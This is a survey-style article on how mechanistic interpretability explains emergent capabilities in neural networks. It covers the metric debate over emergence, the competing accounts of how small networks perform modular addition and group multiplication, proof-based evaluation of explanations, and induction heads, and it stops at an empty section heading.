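# Unifying methods for explaining emergent capabilities in mechanistic interpretability

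## Emergent capabilities, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training then gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors on example data. Nobody writes the steps by which the trained network adds two numbers or completes a sentence, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

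Much recent work in the field concerns language models, networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Some of their abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, with small and medium-sized models failing at a task that a still larger one can do. These abilities would be an ideal subject for mechanistic interpretability if a sudden change in behaviour indicated a change inside the network that researchers could find. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure the behaviour.

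### Two senses of emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) gives the definition that later work usually starts from. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. As scale increases, scores stay near random guessing and then climb. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

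These thresholds vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suspected that better training data and architectural differences were responsible, but no study had separated the possible causes because doing so required too much computation. Parameter count is a proxy for several things that usually grow together, and a mechanistic explanation would have to identify which of them mattered.

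In the second sense of emergence, a network goes from failure to success over a short stretch of a single training run. Researchers call this change a transition. The standard examples are grokking and the formation of induction heads. In grokking, a small network starts to solve unseen arithmetic problems long after it has memorised its training examples. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence.

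The two senses of emergence, across scale and during training, call for different evidence. Models of different sizes are separate networks with separate weights, so researchers cannot watch one turn into another. Within a single training run, they can save the weights every few hundred steps and examine the network before and after a jump in ability. The results do not automatically carry over to scale, because an ability could form abruptly during training in every model of a family while the finished models differed only by degree.

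### The objection from metrics

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. An exact-match score, which gives credit only if every digit is right, then averages p⁵, while a score that counts wrong digits averages 5(1 − p).

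| Chance that each digit is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Wrong digits, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.010 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.078 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.328 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.25 |

The model improves a great deal as p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but exact match only reaches 8%. The smaller improvement from 0.6 to 0.95 then raises exact match to 77%. A small test obscures the early improvement further. At p = 0.2 the model answers about one question in 3,000 correctly on average, so a test of a hundred questions will nearly always record zero.

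To connect p with scale, Schaeffer and colleagues start from the model's average loss per token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Assume that this loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. Then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and exact match on an answer of L tokens is roughly exp(−L(N/c)^α). Nothing in that formula jumps, yet with N on a logarithmic axis its curve looks much like the published cases of emergence. (Errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, as the paper admits.)

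They then rescored real outputs from four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped under exact match but improved steadily under edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. With a larger set of test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the cases that a human annotator had labelled emergent used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model ranks the right option first and 0 otherwise. The team also made emergence appear in small image networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off.

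Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved at model sizes where the headline scores were still flat. Their list of emergent abilities also contains a pattern consistent with the formula, in which longer answers need a higher p: GPT-3 acquires three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and four- to five-digit addition only at 175 billion, though longer sums are harder in other ways too. They still thought the metric was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and because scoring does not explain why a model's intermediate steps get better. The classification argument is now weaker, because the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how much probability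 the model put on the right option. But their account takes the smooth rise of p as given and does not address what changes inside a model to cause it. They also say explicitly that real emergent abilities remain possible.

### Transitions that a smooth average hides

A smooth average can consist of many abrupt changes that happen at different times. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in individual tokens. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed set of texts across more than 110 training runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stays on a plateau, drops over a short interval and levels off again. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and used its centre to mark when the model learned that token. From the spread of these centres and one common shape for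 the drop, they could rebuild the rate at which total loss falls. The pattern held across training steps, amount of data and model size. Model size, which they tested with 60 models, is the axis that matters for Wei's sense of emergence.

Loss is a continuous measure, so the objection about metrics does not directly apply to this result, but there are other reasons to doubt it. Fitting an S-shaped curve gives a centre for almost any falling trajectory, the work is a preprint from one company's laboratory, and predicting a token is not a capability. Wang and colleagues used a smooth power law to forecast loss on whole training samples, so the steps may blur once loss is averaged over a passage of text.

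Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, came closer to a recognisable skill. They trained a three-layer network with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and followed its loss on every output digit. Grouping digits by the shape of their loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, but it did not separate sums that need a carry from sums that do not. So the team divided each change in loss among directions in the space of weights. If the weights move by Δθ between two saved copies of the network, the share that belongs to a direction b is approximately

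(b · ∇L)(b · Δθ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that example; the method adds a correction for curvature. Adding up these shares over training gives one curve per example and direction. Clustering the new curves produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry, against 51% in the best group from ordinary loss curves. About a third of the clusters also showed a breakthrough at a time when the total loss had already gone flat. With ordinary loss curves none did.

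The team has tried this only on small networks, the larger of them a 40-million-parameter model of English, and considers the best choice of directions an open question. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of BERT-type language models, provides a hint of the same thing. In one run, the total loss declined gradually while the model's use of context improved in separate breakthroughs, from long contexts to short ones. Saphra is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds a different kind of evidence. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, even where the average over all runs rises gradually.

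Whether capabilities emerge suddenly is still an open question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Wei's definition but calls the suddenness contested. It seems that scoring created some of the published jumps, and that some transitions in learning are real but happen at different times, so an aggregate measure hides them. A usable definition is that an emergent capability is absent or near chance in smaller or less trained models and appears over a short range of scale or training. This definition leaves out the claim that nobody could have predicted the capability. Anyone who claims that a capability is emergent should name the metric, and preferably report a continuous metric too.

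### Inside a transformer

GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM and BERT are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer contains two kinds of block. The attention block consists of several attention heads. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give to other positions (only to earlier ones, in a model that writes from left to right) and brings information across from them. This is the only way in which information moves between positions. The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function,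 and the block then adds a combination of the neurons' outputs back into the stream. Leaving aside a step that rescales the vectors, a layer turns the stream x into

x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these into probabilities for the next token. Since every block adds to the same vector, a researcher can write a final logit, again ignoring the rescaling, as a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. Much circuit analysis depends on this decomposition, which needs some care because what a late block adds depends on what earlier blocks have already put into the stream.

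### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Heads, neurons and MLP blocks are components, the parts that designers build into a network, but the network's computation may be easier to describe in terms of other parts. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, as a core problem. Many researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of values that a layer's activations can take.

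A hypothesis called superposition would explain why neurons are so often polysemantic. Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of feature directions fᵢ of length one, each multiplied by a strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j by projection gives

fⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), with the sum over all the other features.

If the directions are at right angles, the second term is zero, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d such directions. Many more fit if they overlap slightly. The second term then adds interference, which stays small as long as few features are active at once. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time makes the features hard to tell apart. A popular remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

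A circuit is a subgraph of components or features, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. The mechanism is the computation that the circuit carries out. In the strict causal sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, a mechanism is a function that turns some variables into others in a law-like way. Different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, much as two programs can implement the same algorithm, so finding different attention heads at work in a second model does not show that the model computes the answer differently.

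Researchers use ablation to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. They replace its activation with zero, an average or an unrelated value, and see what the model can no longer do. The choice of replacement affects the result. The component may never take the value zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could harm performance mainly by giving later layers an unusual input, rather than by removing information. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If a second component can do the same work, removing the first may change almost nothing, even though the model normally relies on it. A related test measures faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

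### Three questions about one capability

Explaining an emergent capability can mean explaining what computation the model runs, why that computation formed in training, or why behaviour changed suddenly. In long addition, for example, ablation can support the claim that particular heads and neurons in a trained model line up the digits and handle the carry, but it cannot explain why training produced that computation rather than, say, a large table of memorised sums. Answering that second question requires the training data, the order in which the parts formed, and ideally training runs in which researchers deliberately changed one of these.

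Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, as the table of p⁵ showed, even when nothing abrupt happens in the network. The structure of a circuit can have the same effect, through the same arithmetic. If a mechanism has five parts and gives the right answer only when all five work, steady improvement in each part will look like a jump in the output. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the mechanism and measuring its parts over training or across model sizes.

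### Separate communities, units and tests

The methods for answering these questions come from research communities that developed separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace one of them to about 2016, when researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began to publish analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks. They studied attention patterns, examined individual neurons, and trained probes, small classifiers that try to recover a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. By 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles on image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. This line of work expanded to language models in 2021, after NLP researchers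 had already spent about five years on similar questions.

Many of the newcomers came from AI safety. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers and seldom in academic venues, so they and academic researchers missed some of each other's work. One example is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. A popular guide by the researcher Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of the word "mechanistic": research into causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the output of one particular community, and interpretability research in general. Barez and colleagues report that the scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability",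 but still distinguish six research orientations with different goals and assumptions.

Studies of emergent capabilities explain them in different units, such as attention heads, neurons, learned features or directions in the weights. They also use different scores, including the drop in accuracy after ablation, the share of a model's performance that a circuit recovers, the accuracy of a probe, and the error with which learned features rebuild an activation. The models range from three-layer networks to systems with billions of parameters. These differences make results on addition hard to combine. Wei and colleagues report a threshold at 13 billion parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues report smooth gains in edit distance, and Kangaslahti and colleagues find a breakthrough in digit carrying when they look along one direction in the weights of a 9-million-parameter network. All of these findings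 may be right, but they neither confirm nor contradict one another on what computation the larger models run. Outside researchers could query GPT-3 but could not inspect its internals to check whether it computes a carry.

Comparing methods therefore works best on tasks that researchers have already analysed inside a network in enough detail for others to check. Six cases fit, and they expose different sources of disagreement. Researchers have proposed rival explanations of how one small network performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They have followed induction heads through training, and have used interventions to search for the circuits that pick out indirect objects and copy sequences. Work on two-step factual recall compares learned features with neurons as the units of explanation. Ordinary addition in language models has several explanations,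 and repeating such tasks in other models and architectures tests whether any explanation generalises. The selection favours short tasks with checkable answers, because circuit analysis works best on them, and it is a poor guide to abilities such as planning over many steps. Researchers also chose some of these tasks because their circuits looked findable, without anyone having measured a jump in performance, so each case needs separate evidence that the capability emerged at all.

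## Modular addition: rival explanations of one small network

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed value called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The task has a finite number of questions, each with one right answer, and a one-layer network can learn it perfectly. Several groups have analysed such networks and reached different conclusions about how the networks compute the answer.

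### Grokking

In 2022, researchers training a two-layer transformer on modular addition discovered grokking, the long delay between memorising the training examples and solving unseen ones. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that other teams soon observed grokking in other kinds of deep network, which dispelled some researchers' suspicion that the transformer architecture was the cause.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network. The team trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions for training and the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, so that large weights persist only where they reduce the error. Training accuracy soon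 reached 100%, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

This is an emergent capability in the training sense. The objection about metrics is weak here, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also drops suddenly. But the delay depends on the set-up. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, and with enough training data the training and test losses fell together. The result is not evidence about emergence across model sizes.

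### The Fourier explanation

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, which holds the network's vector for each of the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these key frequencies k, the network represents a number a as the point (cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa)) on a circle, where wₖ = 2πk/113.

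The attention and MLP blocks then combine the points for a and b using the school identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb),

together with the matching one for the sine. The output weights turn these into cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c and add up the results over the key frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the total peaks at the right answer.

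This is easy to check by hand with a smaller modulus, such as 7. Inputs 3 and 6 sum to 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The score for c is the sum over k of cos(2πk(3 + 6 − c)/7).

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
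| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At c = 2, every wave has made a whole number of turns. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62, close to the score for 2. Adding the other frequencies lowers the scores for 1 and 3.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the weights and then by ablation. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions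 raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

An ablation that improves a network is good evidence that the removed parts were not helping, but it also means the ablated network does not reproduce the original exactly. The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

### Progress measures

Once the team understood the mechanism, they used two progress measures to track how it formed across saved copies of the network. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits, so it falls as the Fourier circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

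| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The circuit therefore forms during the plateau, well before test accuracy rises. Accuracy jumps later, during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute both phases to weight decay, because the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Some changes inside the network are still abrupt, since the total size of the weights drops sharply during cleanup and the weights concentrate on far fewer frequencies.

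This account of the transition is very thorough, but the team constructed it in hindsight. Both measures require the list of key frequencies, which the team read off the fully trained network. They also say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and found that some networks use a different one. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention weights fixed at a constant value, which left the MLP block to do all the nonlinear computation. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

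The clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do that, but constant attention can only add the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm works from their average, the midpoint between two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices. A midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, so the method needs an absolute value. The MLP neurons can easily compute one using ReLU, their nonlinear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

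For one frequency the two scores are:

- clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is small when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. In the modulus 7 example, 3 and 6 are nearly opposite at k = 1, where the factor is 0.22. At k = 2 they are neighbours and the factor is 0.90, and at k = 3 it is 0.62. Weighting the columns of the table by these factors gives 1.75 for the right answer and at most 0.22 for any other. The pizza algorithm gives the same answer as the clock, but with less than half the margin.

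Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b with constant attention, as the pizza formula predicts, but not with ordinary attention. They also compared how the output responds to a small change in each of the two input embeddings. These responses should match in the pizza but generally not in the clock. Their similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. Finally, they cut the constant-attention network's embeddings down to a single circle, and accuracy fell to 33%, with the failures at particular values of a − b. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91%, because each circle helps at values where another is weak.

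Researchers could have mistaken the clock for the right explanation of both networks, because the most striking evidence for it, circular embeddings and a handful of key frequencies, also appears in the pizza. On the isolated circles, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher with no rival formula to try might have been satisfied with 75%.

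Zhong and colleagues then varied a setting that blends constant attention with ordinary attention. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Accuracy was perfect on both sides of the switch, so the change can't be detected from behaviour. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had cleanly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The pizza and clock explanations, as the team described them, don't cover the rest.

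### Two accounts of group operations

Modular addition is a group, meaning a set of elements with an associative rule for combining any two of them, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two elements means performing one rearrangement after the other. S₅ is harder than addition because order matters. It also led to a dispute like the one over clocks and pizzas, but this one was about the same task and the same kind of network.

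Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the clock based on representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each group element x so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. An irreducible representation, or irrep, does not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, each frequency of the clock corresponds to an irrep. On this account, a network embeds x and y as ρ(x) and ρ(y), uses its neurons to multiply them, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹. The trace is largest when z = x ⋆ y. The account drew on the important observation that each neuron's weights combine matrix entries from a single irrep.

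Stander, Yu and colleagues argued for a different explanation, based on cosets, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets are shifted copies of it that together make up the whole group. In S₅, for example, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 2 form a coset. Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup, and that its two inputs cancel when the product x ⋆ y falls in a particular coset X. If the neuron is active, the answer is not in X, and its output favours the elements outside X. With enough neurons ruling out different cosets, only the right answer is left.

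They supported this with interventions on a trained network, and every result agreed with the coset account. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53 and found much the same results. The coset mechanism cannot be at work in those networks, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has only trivial subgroups. Each figure in the table is an average over 128 training runs.

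| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

If the interventions had failed, they would have cast serious doubt on the coset account, but their success was only weak evidence for it because networks with another mechanism pass the same tests.

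### How the two accounts merged

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in all the S₅ networks they examined fit both descriptions. Each earlier team had been right about individual neurons but had not worked out how they combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen. The coset account was also incomplete, because many choices of weights cancel in the right places and some of them would give wrong answers.

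The merged account rests on what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep shuffle among themselves. For S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, one ρ-set is the four corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, the simplest useful one is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. An ideal circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and all its neurons share one further vector a. The circuit's score for candidate z is

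f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

with the sum over all pairs. Because ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the set, relabelling the pairs moves x and y out of the ReLU:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

The score now depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = x ⋆ y. With the five-vector set, the sum is a constant minus a weighted count of the objects that this rearrangement moves, where the weights are never negative. The identity moves nothing, so no other candidate can score higher than the right answer.

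Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. In the earlier results, networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional irreps much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the common irrep has five vectors, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the irreps, networks favour those whose smallest ρ-set has fewer vectors. The merged description therefore helps explain why training produces one circuit rather than another, which neither earlier description did.

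### Turning an explanation into a proof

Since interventions had failed to separate the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned to a stricter test, which uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had developed this method on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running every input proves the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to that accuracy with less computation, because it describes the network in a compressed form. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out the virtues of a good explanation, treats the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

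Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes the network's weights and a description of each neuron's role. It works in four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every other in the idealised network. Its symmetry means that a single input is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
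4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds that limit. The real network must answer those correctly.

The program has to return a valid bound even when the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only produce a weak bound. For a group of size |G| and a network with m neurons, brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³ and the program takes time proportional to m|G|².

The team trained 100 networks on S₅, and their true accuracy over all 14,400 input pairs averaged 100%. The program based on the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The bounds averaged 50.4% because roughly half were close to 100% and the rest were 0%. A similar program based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

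Many of the zeros came from networks that the ρ-set account does not describe. On inspection, the team found that the account fails in 45% of the networks, because the vector a varies between neurons or some of the pairs are missing. Among the other 55%, the average bound was 91.7%. So nearly half of these networks do the task perfectly by means that nobody fully understands, even though every one of them passes the per-neuron checks from the two earlier papers. Wu and colleagues say they would not have noticed this without the failed proofs. For another group, A₅, 78% of the networks departed from the account.

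A low bound does not refute an explanation, because someone has to translate the informal account into a program, and one overcautious step can ruin the bound. Wu and colleagues concede that this may have happened to the coset account, which is partly right. The timing also leaves out the work of finding each neuron's role. That process is unreliable, so they ran it several times per network and kept the best result. They also failed to get a useful bound on the loss instead of the accuracy.

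### One algorithm behind clock and pizza?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs without attention all carry out the same algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which states that remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A network could therefore add modulo 15 by tracking the two remainders separately, but this doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by except 1.

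McCracken and colleagues solve this by relaxing the idea of a coset. Their "approximate coset" contains the numbers within a few steps of the right answer, wrapping round at the modulus, where the step size depends on the frequency. In the table for modulus 7, the k = 1 column is positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3 (step size 1), the k = 2 column for 2, 5 and 6 (step size 4), and the k = 3 column for 0, 2 and 4 (step size 5). Only 2, the right answer, is in all three sets. On their account, every network narrows down the answer by intersecting sets like these, and clock and pizza are two ways to compute them.

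The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it uses m frequencies chosen at random for modulus n. With probability at least q, the right answer then beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, q = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, this gives six frequencies, and for a modulus ten times larger it gives eight. Nanda's network used five. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs on a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies does grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The proof assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, a pattern they report across architectures, depths and random seeds. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes first-layer neurons in the same way, and attributes the difference between clock and pizza to what happens to the embeddings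 after attention.

Whether this makes them one algorithm depends on how much detail the description has to keep. The shared template leaves out the pizza's dependence on a − b, so predicting which sums will fail when part of a network is damaged still requires knowing which version the network uses. Almost any run of steps also qualifies as an approximate coset, and a neuron that follows one wave and passes through a ReLU is automatically active on such a run. The substantive findings are therefore that the neurons do follow single waves and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly. Deciding when two networks run the same algorithm requires a formal definition, which causal abstraction tries to supply.

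The two unifications are not quite consistent with each other either. McCracken and colleagues say the coset results refute the representation-theory account, while Wu and colleagues found both descriptions true of the same neurons.

### What made agreement possible

Wu and colleagues compared accounts of the same task in the same architecture, so differences between models could not explain a disagreement. Group theory gave them an exact statement of the task and a concept, the ρ-set, that covers both earlier descriptions. They could train 100 networks to see how often an account held, run every possible input to measure the true accuracy, and apply a test that either account could fail.

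Large language models offer very little of this. They have far too many possible inputs to run, and for most of what they do, nobody can write a formula for the right answer. (Ordinary addition is an exception, which is one reason researchers keep returning to it.) Training 100 copies of a large model is not feasible. Nanda and colleagues point out that their networks solve one task with one circuit, whereas larger models have many circuits for much harder tasks, and even the small network took a great deal of manual work. Gross and colleagues, who tested compact proofs only on one-layer networks, found that small, patternless differences between a network and its explanation add up and weaken the bound.

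The control experiment should be easier to transfer to language models. Wu and colleagues showed the weakness of the coset interventions by running them on networks that could not contain the coset mechanism. Researchers can run the same kind of control for a language model whenever they have a comparison model in which their explanation must be false.

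## Induction heads: a capability followed through training

The networks that add modulo 113 perform only that task, but induction heads form in ordinary language models. They form early in training, and quickly enough for the change to be visible on the loss curve. They contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later parts without any change to its weights. They are therefore a good test of whether researchers can trace a transition in a language model to a known mechanism.

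### A circuit of two heads

If a text contains the tokens A B C A B and the pattern repeats, the next token is C. An attention head compares a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key at every earlier position, and gives more weight to the positions whose keys match the query better.

The circuit starts with a previous-token head in an early layer. At each position, this head attends to the previous token and copies information about it into the residual stream.

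| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | after A | after B | after C | after A |

At position 5 the current token is B, so the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query that matches the mark "after B" at position 3. The head attends there, copies the token C and raises its logit. The procedure is the same for any A, B and C, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training. A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the key at position 3 must contain information about position 2, and only an earlier attention head can bring it there.

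Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. More than one circuit can pass this test. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of a second method, in which the earlier head works at position 5 instead. It finds the previous B at position 2 and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. A count of induction heads therefore doesn't show which of the two circuits a model uses.

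### The transition in language models

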